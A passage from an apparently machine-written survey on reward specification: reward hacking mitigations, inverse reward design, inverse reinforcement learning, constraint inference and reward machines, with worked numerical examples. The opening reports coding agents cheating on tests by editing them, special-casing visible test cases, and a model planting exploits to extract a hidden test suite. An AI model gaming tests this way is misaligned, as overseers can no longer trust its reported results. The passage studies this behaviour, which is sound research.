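| Anti-hacking prompt | Claude Opus 4.6 | computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |

Instructions alone are therefore unreliable, and in one case the prompt was associated with more hacking. Letting models ask for a human worked well for OpenAI's models but made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

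Hiding the tests reduced cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Letting them read but not edit the tests restored their performance and reduced cheating, especially by models that mainly edited tests, such as Opus 4.1. Agents could still add exceptions for the test cases they saw. Hidden tests can also leak. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the organisation METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite.

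Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80 to 83 percent, but it also raised the rate of cheating on contradictory ones from 33 to 38 percent. Language models that read the agents' work afterwards caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench.

### The written reward as evidence

The penalties for side effects described earlier limit the damage an incomplete reward can do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead has the agent treat the reward itself as possibly wrong. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training map has no lava, so she doesn't think to penalize it. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may later drive through lava.

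Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward the better it works in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V).

V is the average true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training map, and β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each candidate for the true reward.

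Suppose two candidates for Alice's true reward differ only in the penalty for crossing lava, which is 0 in one and 6 in the other. On a map without lava, the robot's behaviour has the same value under both, so the reward Alice wrote doesn't favour either candidate. A candidate that rewards grass more than dirt becomes less probable, because the reward she wrote would have been a bad choice if that were her aim. The robot can therefore trust what she wrote about grass while remaining unsure about lava.

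The robot also has to plan cautiously. A shortcut across the lava that saves 4 points is worth +4 under one candidate and −2 under the other. If the candidates are equally likely, the average is +1, so a robot that maximizes the average would take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot samples several candidates, assumes the worst of them at each step, and goes around the lava.

In the simulations, the training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and 5 percent of each test map was lava. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a program that classified each square as dirt, grass or target, because the program could mistake lava for the target.

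A robot that assumes the worst of anything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer about such cases instead. The method also needs a set of candidate reward functions that includes one close to the true reward. The experiments used simulated designers in small grid worlds, so they don't show how well the method handles the mistakes real people make.

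Calculating the probabilities exactly is usually impractical, because it requires comparing Alice's reward with every other reward she could have written. One of the paper's approximations avoids this comparison. The robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's reward, then infers the true reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

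## Can an agent infer the goal from behaviour?

Inverse reward design needs a reward function that someone has already written. Many tasks have no written reward function, but there are records of people doing them, such as drivers' routes or doctors' treatment decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from such demonstrations, usually assuming the transition rules are known.

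Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem to AI researchers in 2000. Rudolf Kálmán had studied a version of it for control systems in 1964, and economists developed closely related methods from the 1980s. Rawat and Rust (2026) trace this history in detail in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

An observer that has inferred a driver's dislike of tolls and delays can use it to help choose a detour when a bridge on the driver's route closes. If the observer had instead copied what the driver does in each state, it would have only the blocked route.

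The basic difficulty is that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. Rewards that vary between states can be just as hard to tell apart. For example, an agent that moves from A to B may like B or dislike A (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*).

### Margins, features and probabilities

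Ng and Russell avoided the zero reward by looking for a reward function under which the demonstrated policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest possible margin. In 2006, Nathan Ratliff and colleagues refined the idea by requiring a wider margin over policies that differ more from the demonstration.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that an agent can sometimes match someone's performance without knowing their exact reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and money. Suppose a toll road takes 20 minutes and costs £4, a free road takes 40 minutes, and a driver uses the toll road on 12 days out of 16. The driver averages 25 minutes and £3 a day. A learner with the same averages gets the same average reward as the driver, whatever weights the driver gives to time and money. This approach, called apprenticeship learning, does not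 identify the weights.

Margin methods treat the demonstration as the winner, and real demonstrations rarely are. If this driver always chose the better road, only a tie between the roads could explain why they use both. That conclusion ignores the fact that they take the toll road three times as often. Later methods therefore assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a)).

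Q(s, a) is the reward for action a plus the expected value of what follows. The number β measures rationality. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at high values they almost always take the best action. For two roads with nothing to follow, the ratio of the probabilities is exp(β × difference in reward). The driver's ratio is 12 to 4, so the best fit is

β × difference in reward = ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

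Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed in 2007, assigns a probability to every candidate reward instead of choosing one. Suppose β is 1 and the observer considers three values for the toll road's advantage, all equally likely at first. After 16 days, an advantage of 1.10 has a probability of 87 percent, no advantage has 11 percent, and an advantage of 3 has 2 percent.

Brian Ziebart and colleagues arrived at a similar rule in 2008 from a different principle. Many policies produce the same average features as the demonstrations, and they chose the most random of these, since it assumes the least beyond the data. This is called maximum-entropy IRL, entropy being a measure of randomness. Its solution has the exponential form above, and finding the weights is the same as maximizing the likelihood, the probability that the model gives to the observed actions. For a reward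 with weights θ, the gradient of the log-likelihood, which shows how to change the weights to improve the fit, is

observed feature totals − feature totals expected under θ.

In the driver's case, suppose the only feature is a day on the toll road and β is 1. At a weight of 0, the model predicts 8 such days but the record has 12, so the gradient is +4 and the algorithm raises the weight. At 0.40, the model predicts 9.6 days and the gradient is +2.4. At 1.10, it predicts 12 days, the gradient is 0, and the algorithm stops.

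For longer tasks, each adjustment has three steps:

1. Work backwards from later states to earlier ones to calculate Q under the current weights.
2. Work forwards with the resulting policy to calculate the expected feature totals.
3. Change the weights in the direction of the gradient.

The algorithm therefore solves a full planning problem for every adjustment, which limited the method to small environments for years. In environments with chance events, the 2008 version also made risky actions look attractive, because it counted the randomness of the world as well as the randomness of the person's choices. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this flaw in 2010 by counting only the randomness of the person's choices.

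*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the maximum-entropy model and the economists' standard model predict exactly the same behaviour, so an observer can't tell from records of behaviour which is true. When a driver chooses between a toll road and a free road, the economists' model assumes that the driver always takes the better one, sometimes for reasons the observer can't see, such as an errand near the free road. The maximum-entropy model assumes that the driver's choices are partly random.

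### Routes in Google Maps

The largest published application is in Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. The road network has about 200 million states, each a stretch of road, and the researchers trained their models on 110 million trips from two weeks. The largest model has 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every connection in the network, and training it took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

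A reward suits route planning better than a copied policy. The program calculates and stores the reward for each stretch of road once, and an ordinary route search then uses these rewards to find the best route between any two places. A policy would have to make a new decision at every junction for every request.

The researchers counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route. These are the results in nine metropolitan areas:

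| Method | Cars | Mopeds and scooters |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-set penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy, simple reward | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| Maximum entropy, largest reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| New algorithm, largest reward | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Worldwide, the new algorithm raised the share of exact matches for cars from 42.8 to 49.6 percent, a relative gain of about 16 percent over the hand-set penalties. For mopeds and scooters, the relative gain was about 24 percent in the areas tested. Most of the improvement comes from the larger reward function, since the new algorithm improves little on maximum entropy with the same reward. Its main benefit is that it trains 70 percent faster. It considers many possible routes for the first ten steps and only the single best route after that.

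Some of what the model learned isn't a preference. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly listed a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large reward that cancelled the penalty for private roads. This improved the routes, but IRL represented an error in the description of the environment as a driver preference. The trips also came from people who had navigation switched on, so some of the routes probably reflect the app's suggestions.

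### Rewards that no amount of data can separate

More demonstrations make the estimate more precise. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that for rewards with known features, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier bounds on the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's shrank only in proportion to 1/√n. After 16 days, the standard error of the driver's estimated preference is about 0.58, so the estimate of 1.10 is barely distinguishable from 0. After 1,600 days at the same ratio, the standard error would be about 0.06.

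The theorem measures the error in a way that gives no weight to changes in the reward that don't affect behaviour. Some of those changes are large. In 1999, Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described a whole family of them, called potential shaping, which includes adding a potential-based reward like the one for the boat's progress along the course. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, called its potential, and set

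r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s).

The gains and losses cancel, as they do when the boat completes a full circle. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and no policy can change it, so all policies rank in the same order under the new reward as under the old one.

Suppose the toll road ends at a north car park and the free road at a south one, and the driver walks to the office from either. Ignoring discounting, these two rewards differ only by a potential of −1.10 at the north car park:

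| Step | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Toll road to the north car park | 1.10 | 0 |
| Free road to the south car park | 0 | 0 |
| Walk from the north car park | 0 | 1.10 |
| Walk from the south car park | 0 | 0 |

Under A the driver likes the toll road, and under B the driver likes the walk that follows it. With β equal to 1, A and B both predict that the driver takes the toll road on 75 percent of days, so a longer record of these choices cannot show which is correct.

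Kang's note also states the converse. If two rewards lead to the same behaviour under the soft-choice rule, in the same environment and with the same discount, they differ only by potential shaping. Behaviour therefore identifies the reward only up to a potential. Two economists had found the converse in 2002, and *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) established it for this model.

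The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. If roadworks redirect the toll road to the south car park, a driver with reward A still takes the toll road on 75 percent of days, while a driver with reward B has no reason to prefer it and takes it on 50 percent. An agent that had learned the wrong reward would plan badly after the change.

The observer can also use the same change to tell the two rewards apart. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. If the driver counted each later step at half its value, reward A would still predict 75 percent, but reward B would predict 63 percent.

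*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper, explains that behaviour in two environments does not identify the reward if some change to the reward counts as potential shaping in both. A slight difference between the environments can be nearly useless in practice. If the roadworks redirected the toll road on only one day in a hundred, the predictions under rewards A and B would be 75.0 and 74.8 percent, and an observer would need well over 100,000 days to tell them apart.

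When a second environment isn't available, economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state by assumption. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, that action is replacement, because its cost is known. Kang proves that fixing these rewards is enough to recover all the others. In the car-park example, setting the rewards for both walks to 0 leaves reward A as the only candidate.

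If the assumption is wrong, the model still fits the data perfectly but can fail when conditions change. A perfect fit proves little because, as Rawat and Rust point out, the reward r(s, a) = log P(a | s) reproduces any behaviour. A better test is whether the model predicts what people do under new conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study in which Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang modelled how people read serial fiction, setting the reward for giving up a story to 0. Their model learned from one group of readers and accurately predicted how another group behaved in a field experiment.

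Machine-learning researchers have tried to learn the split between reward and potential. Adversarial IRL, from 2018, trains one network for each part, along with a policy trained to behave indistinguishably from the demonstrator. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which researchers disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. A policy learned by imitation failed completely, but the robot learned a new, crawling gait from the separated reward. Kang shows that the method is guaranteed to find the right split only if the reward depends on the state alone, actions have predictable effects, the states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. Reward A violates the first condition because it depends on which road the driver takes.

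An agent may also have to act while several rewards still fit the observed behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose planning with the average of those rewards, which minimizes the average loss. If A and B are equally likely, the average reward is 0.55 for both the toll road and the northern walk, so the agent would still choose the toll road after the roadworks.

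The result depends on which rewards go into the average. Lazzati and Metelli show that even an apparently neutral choice, treating all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, makes some policies more probable than others before anyone has seen a demonstration.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Every estimate so far assumed a value for β. The data fix only the product of β and the preference, so these three drivers fit the 16 days equally well:

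| Driver | β | Advantage of the toll road |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly rational, mild preference | 2 | 0.55 |
| Careless, strong preference | 0.2 | 5.49 |
| Systematically chooses the worse road | −1 | −1.10 |

An agent that only has to pick a road for this person can treat the first two drivers as the same, since both prefer the toll road. The difference between them matters when the agent weighs the preference against something else, such as another passenger's wishes. The third driver's choices are the opposite of what that driver wants, so an agent that copied them would pick the wrong road every day.

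In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call the rule that turns a reward into behaviour a planner, and prove that any reward fits any behaviour given a suitable planner. Observing the agent in other environments can resolve the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, but it can't resolve this one, because an agent that maximises a reward behaves the same in every environment as one that minimises the negative of that reward.

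Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward, and argue that this favours the wrong answers. Three absurd explanations are always available:

- the person follows a fixed policy and wants nothing;
- the person wants to take exactly the actions they take, and does so perfectly;
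- the person wants to avoid exactly those actions, and fails perfectly.

A program can produce each of these explanations from the person's policy with a few extra lines, so hardly any explanation of the same behaviour can be much shorter. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe human error in detail, such as the fact that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Even if a sensible explanation were short, reversing both the planner and the reward would add only two minus signs, so an agent couldn't use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

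The part of the argument about the reversed pair has a short proof, but the claim that sensible explanations are much longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples of how people's judgements of rationality vary. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right explanation is very short, but they would need to know it first.

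People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a few would be enough for an agent to infer goals. IRL methods already make such an assumption when they set β above 0, which excludes the third driver. The assumption is reasonable for a choice of road but less so for gambling or procrastination, where people may repeatedly act against their own aims.

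Another reply is to study people's mistakes where their goal is known. Rawat and Rust cite research on professional tennis players. It is safe to assume that the players want to win, so the researchers could infer what they believe about where to serve, and found that some of those beliefs are distorted. An agent could measure someone's errors in such a setting and correct for them elsewhere. It would have to assume that the person makes the same kinds of error in both settings, which is also a normative assumption, though an easier one to defend.

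The assumptions will never be exactly right, so it matters how much a wrong one distorts the inferred reward. Suppose reward B is correct and the driver counts later steps at half value, and so takes the toll road on 63 percent of days. An observer who assumes no discounting will conclude that the walk is worth 0.55 to the driver, half its real value. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) sets out to determine exactly which errors of this kind each standard method can tolerate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors.

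### When the person knows the agent is learning

IRL usually assumes that the demonstrator pursues their own goal while the agent watches, without trying to teach it. A person who knows that the agent is learning from them can choose actions that make the goal clearer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game between the person and the agent, now usually called an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is.

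Suppose a person will fetch one piece of fruit and a robot will then fetch nine more. To the person, an apple is worth 1 and a pear is worth either 0.6 or 1.3. The robot considers both pear values equally likely. Pears grow further away, and the extra walk subtracts 0.5 from the total value if the person makes it but nothing if the robot does.

Someone acting alone would take the apple whether or not they like pears, because an apple is worth 1 and even a pear they like is worth only 0.8 after the walk. The robot would learn nothing from this choice. It would then fetch nine more apples, because a pear is worth only 0.95 on average, and the total would be 10. If the person likes pears and takes one to show it, the robot fetches nine more pears and the total is 0.8 + 9 × 1.3 = 12.5.

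The person gives up 0.2 to teach the assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that the best demonstrations for a person acting alone are not always the best in the game, according to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They also showed that finding the best pair of policies reduces to solving a single partially observable decision process. The person's goal is a part of the state that the assistant can't observe.

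Such problems are hard to solve, and for years researchers studied only tiny examples with about ten possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much larger one in a world modelled on the game Minecraft. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to the score, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

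An assistant trained with PPO, the standard learning algorithm from the earlier safety tests, had to guess the goal and learn to act on its guess at the same time. Because most of its early guesses were wrong, it learned to build almost nothing. Even with extra help in training, it built only 7 percent of the house.

One part of AssistanceZero's network predicts the finished house, another predicts the person's next action, and a search program uses both predictions to plan. Working with the same simulated builder, this assistant built 27 percent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158.

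Training also needs a model of the person, and here the researchers could measure how wrong the usual assumption of near-perfect rationality is. They recorded five people building houses, 18 sessions in all, and compared several models with the recordings:

| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house built alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes reward, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
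| Maximizes reward, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates the recordings | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates the recordings and plans ahead | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximizing models built much faster than people but predicted their actions very badly. The imitating model predicted people's actions well but built too slowly, because its small errors added up. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the combination in the fourth row to train their final assistant.

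Human participants then each built the same house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the expert's at 4.0. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than when building alone. In one case, the assistant built the walls too high, the person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant removed the rest.

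The imitating assistant learned from only nine sessions with a human helper in its final stage of training, so the comparison may overstate AssistanceZero's advantage. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test learning from human ratings, the usual way to train chatbots, because raters would struggle to judge single moves such as a step to the left. They argue that assistance games would avoid a weakness of training on ratings, which is that it rewards an assistant for whatever the rater approves of, including answers that only look right.

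In the Minecraft game, the true goal determines the reward during training, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling the simulated person. This works because the researchers chose the goals and could check every block. For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play a user with a given task and another could judge whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then learn to satisfy the judge, and any mistake the judge made consistently would become part of the goal.

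## Can an agent infer constraints and task steps from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning explains behaviour by what a person wants, but some behaviour makes more sense as obedience to a rule. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a walker who is in a hurry to reach a goal and can cross either of two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but a lion is sitting on it, so the walker takes the other. An observer who knows that the walker is in a hurry can conclude that something rules out the lower bridge, even without seeing the lion.

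An observer who doesn't know the goal can't draw this conclusion, since the walker might like the view from the upper bridge. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known, and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour the reward doesn't. Anwar and colleagues argue that the main task is often easy to write down, while the list of things to avoid is long and mostly unstated.

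### How much evidence is a detour?

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the maximum-entropy model, in which people take paths with higher rewards exponentially more often. A constraint removes every path that breaks it, and the remaining paths become more likely in proportion. If an unconstrained person would take one of the removed paths with probability p, the constraint makes N demonstrations that all obey it more likely by a factor of

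1 / (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose four equally likely paths lead through a park, two of them cross a certain cell, and all five demonstrations avoid it. If the cell is allowed, each demonstrated path has a probability of 1/4, and the five together have a probability of 1/1,024. If the cell is forbidden, these probabilities rise to 1/2 and 1/32, so the demonstrations are 32 times as likely with the constraint as without it.

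But five people who were free to cross the cell would all avoid it by chance one time in 32. In a park with 100 permitted cells like this one, about three would look forbidden. The conclusion also depends on how common bans are. If only 1 cell in 100 is forbidden, the five demonstrations raise the probability of a ban from 1 percent to 24 percent, and it takes eleven demonstrations to reach 95 percent.

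Choosing the constraints with the highest likelihood makes the problem worse, because forbidding more never makes the demonstrations less likely as long as none of them breaks the new rule. If all five people took the same path, forbidding the other three would multiply the likelihood by 1,024. With no limit on the possible constraints, the best-fitting answer is always to forbid everything that nobody was seen doing. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time:

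1. Calculate how often an unconstrained person would enter each cell, take each action or encounter each feature of the terrain at least once.
2. Among those that appear in no demonstration, forbid the one with the highest probability.
3. Recalculate the expected paths under the new constraint.
4. Stop when another constraint would bring the expected paths only slightly closer to the observed ones.

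One test of the method used a 9 × 9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations. The method found forbidden cells, a forbidden action and a forbidden type of terrain, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so few demonstrations would have included that move even without a ban, and its absence was no evidence of one.

They also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, dividing the floor into cells one foot square. They had learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The method detected an obstacle in the middle, but it also marked three free cells and missed some blocked ones. A lower stopping threshold would have added the missing cells, but probably more false ones too.

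The formula also helps in choosing demonstrations. If 90 percent of the likely paths from some starting point cross a cell that may be banned, two detours around it from that point multiply the likelihood of a ban by 100, more than five detours did in the park. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods may need many demonstrations and develops an active method in response.

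### Robots with continuous movements

Checking cells one by one doesn't work for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous variables, so Anwar and colleagues train a neural network to score each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed). Training alternates between two steps. First, an agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current constraints. The network is then updated to raise its scores for what the demonstrator does and lower them for what the agent does. An extra term pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible. The method needs a simulator but not the transition rules.

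In one test, an agent was supposed to drive laps around a track and earned 3 points each time it entered a marked square. Without constraints, it earned points by moving back and forth over one marked square instead of driving laps. When given constraints learned from a driver who completed the laps, it drove around the track as intended.

The other tests used two simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant with 113 state variables. Both could run backwards more easily than forwards, but a hidden rule forbade positions more than 3 units behind the start. Agents trained with the inferred constraints matched the demonstrator, and so did agents trained with a method adapted from imitation learning.

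The two methods gave different results when the researchers reused Ant's constraints for a robot with a different body and task, and for an Ant with two disabled legs. With the imitation-based constraints, the new robots never broke the rule but received less reward than robots that ignored it, which suggests that those constraints also ruled out harmless behaviour. Only Anwar and colleagues' constraints let the new robots match an expert. However, a boundary at a fixed position is easy to transfer because it doesn't depend on what the robot is doing.

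### Forbidden states and hopeless states

Other rules depend on how the demonstrator moves. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who has to avoid trees. A competent driver also avoids every state from which a crash is inevitable, such as heading for a tree at high speed from a metre away. They prove that the optimal policies are the same whether the driver is told to avoid only the trees or all of these states as well. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which rule the driver was given, and the inference method recovers the larger set.

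The car in the earlier shielding example needs 3 squares to stop from speed 3, so its driver is never 2 squares from the cliff at that speed. An observer would infer that this state is forbidden. That rule is too strict for a car that can slow by 2 units per step, which needs only 1 square to stop, and too lax for a car on ice. An observer who wants to reuse the rule for another car has to work out where the cliff is, which requires knowing how the first car brakes.

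If the agent has the same body as the demonstrator, the larger set is more useful, because a shield has to keep the agent out of that set. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses inferred constraints to train such a safeguard.

### A rule or a strong dislike?

A person who avoids a place may be obeying a rule or may just dislike the place. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, under the soft-choice rule, every task that limits average cost produces the same behaviour as some task that instead penalises the cost.

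The driver who took the toll road on 75 percent of days shows how a constraint can affect the inferred reward. With β equal to 1, that share implied an advantage of 1.10 for the toll road. But if the driver's employer pays for tolls on at most 75 percent of days, any advantage of 1.10 or more fits the record. For example, a driver for whom the toll road has an advantage of 2 would use it on 88 percent of days without the limit, but stops at 75. Even an observer who knows about the limit can't tell these drivers apart until the employer lifts it.

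Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a separate constraint is unnecessary during learning. Earlier methods learn a cost function and, in the same loop, adjust the multiplier that sets its weight. If the cost function can take any scale, it can absorb the multiplier, so ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is enough.

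They compared this simpler method with an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' method on five simulated robots. The simpler method broke the hidden limits less often on most summary measures, and with a few changes to the training it also earned more reward. On one robot, the improved version rarely broke the limits even when 80 percent of the demonstrations contained violations, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method can't learn a rule that even one demonstration breaks. The results varied widely between runs, and the two methods compared used different learning algorithms, so the comparison doesn't show that the simpler method is always better.

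Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that a penalty is easier to learn. In their bounds, learning a separate constraint takes about 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples, or 100 times as many when the discount factor γ is 0.9. But they also prove that a penalty can fail to keep an agent safe in a new environment.

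The earlier delivery robot, limited to an average of 2 minutes in a crowded square, makes the difference concrete. A penalty of 2 per minute made its fast route (reward 10, 3 minutes) and its slow route (reward 6, 1 minute) equally good. If the reward for the fast route rises to 14, the results are:

| What the agent carries over | Fast route | Slow route | Behaviour | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
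| Penalty of 2 per minute | 14 − 6 = 8 | 6 − 2 = 4 | always fast | 3 |
| Limit of 2 minutes, new multiplier of 4 | 14 − 12 = 2 | 6 − 4 = 2 | each route half the time | 2 |

Hugessen and colleagues write that their learned function loses nothing in transfer. That claim is compatible with this result because they would use the function as a constraint and calculate a new multiplier for each task, which avoids the danger of keeping the old weight.

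*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that there may be no single penalty that explains the behaviour of two people who obey the same limit but have different goals. The example also illustrates this, because to split its time evenly the robot needs a penalty difference between the routes of 4 in the first task and 8 in the second.

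Lindner and colleagues' method needs neither the reward nor the transition rules. If two policies keep their average costs within the limits, so does any random mixture of them. The agent therefore considers only policies whose average features match some mixture of the demonstrations. If the only feature is time in the square and safe demonstrators average between 0.5 and 2 minutes, the agent may choose any average in that range. It can't choose 2.5 minutes, even if the real limit is 3, and it can't avoid the square altogether. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of policies is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions, so the agent needs more varied demonstrations to gain more freedom.

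### Inferring the order of steps

The constraints discussed so far apply to single states and actions or to total costs. To infer a rule such as "fetch coffee, then go to the office", an agent has to compare conditions on whole runs. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) search a large pool of such conditions for the most probable one, again using the maximum-entropy principle. An inferred condition is either satisfied or not, so it can be combined with others using "and", whereas adding two learned rewards requires deciding how much each should count.

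An agent can infer the order of steps in much the same way as it infers a forbidden cell. Suppose a robot visits both the coffee machine and the office in five demonstrations, always the coffee machine first. If a robot free to choose would use this order half the time, the demonstrations are 32 times as likely under `F (coffee ∧ F office)`, which requires the order, as under `F coffee ∧ F office`, which allows either order. If the coffee machine is on the way to the office, the robot would go there first anyway, so the demonstrations are almost no evidence of a required order.

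The number of possible conditions is the main obstacle. The coffee errand's automaton has four states and reads three kinds of square, so its table has 12 entries and about 17 million ways to fill them in. Researchers have made the search manageable in several ways:

- *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2021) considers only formulas with three parts: what must always hold, what must eventually happen, and in what order. It uses runs that someone has labelled acceptable or unacceptable, and gives a probability for each formula.
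- *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) turns the problem into a series of simpler ones, such as finding a small automaton that accepts some example sequences and rejects others.
- Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, reduce the time needed to evaluate a candidate. With a compact diagram of all possible runs, the time grows polynomially with the length of a run instead of exponentially.

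An agent can also learn a reward machine, an automaton that outputs rewards, from its own experience. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), which extends a 2019 paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues, does this for agents that see only part of the state. The machine has to supply the memory these agents lack, so the method searches for one that divides the task into stages in which the best action depends only on the agent's current observation. In three partially observable environments, agents with learned machines did significantly better than three standard learning algorithms, A3C, PPO and ACER.

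That method requires access to the rewards. The 2025 paper *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* describes a method that infers the machine from an optimal policy without access to the rewards or the machine's states. It uses behaviour that position alone can't explain. If a robot in the same corridor sometimes turns towards the coffee machine and sometimes towards the office, its task must have at least two stages, and the histories before each turn show what separates them. The method can't distinguish between two machines that lead to the same behaviour.

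Language models are used in this field mostly to translate written instructions into formulas. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* describes this use and treats learning from examples as a separate approach. A system could combine the two by having a language model propose candidate formulas, with prior probabilities, and then scoring each one against the demonstrations. If a model trained on text about gardens gives a ban on crossing flower beds a probability of 50 percent instead of 1 percent, the same five detours raise it to 97 percent instead of 24. The agent would then need fewer demonstrations, but it would need more of them to correct a wrong formula that the model had given a high probability.

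When several formulas still fit, the agent can ask a person about a run that some of them accept and others reject. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies this approach to temporal logic. For the coffee errand, the agent would only need to ask whether a run that visits the office before the coffee machine counts as a success.

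## How can an agent learn unknown transition rules?

Most methods for inferring a goal or a constraint assume known transition rules. If the rules are unknown, an agent can infer them from recorded transitions, each a state, an action and the state that followed. The agent thereby learns a world model, an approximation of the rules that it can use to predict and plan.

### Counting outcomes

The simplest world model is a table of frequencies. Suppose a robot tries to climb a ramp 100 times and succeeds 70 times, so that it estimates its chance of success at 0.7. Hoeffding's bound limits how far off the estimate is likely to be after n trials:

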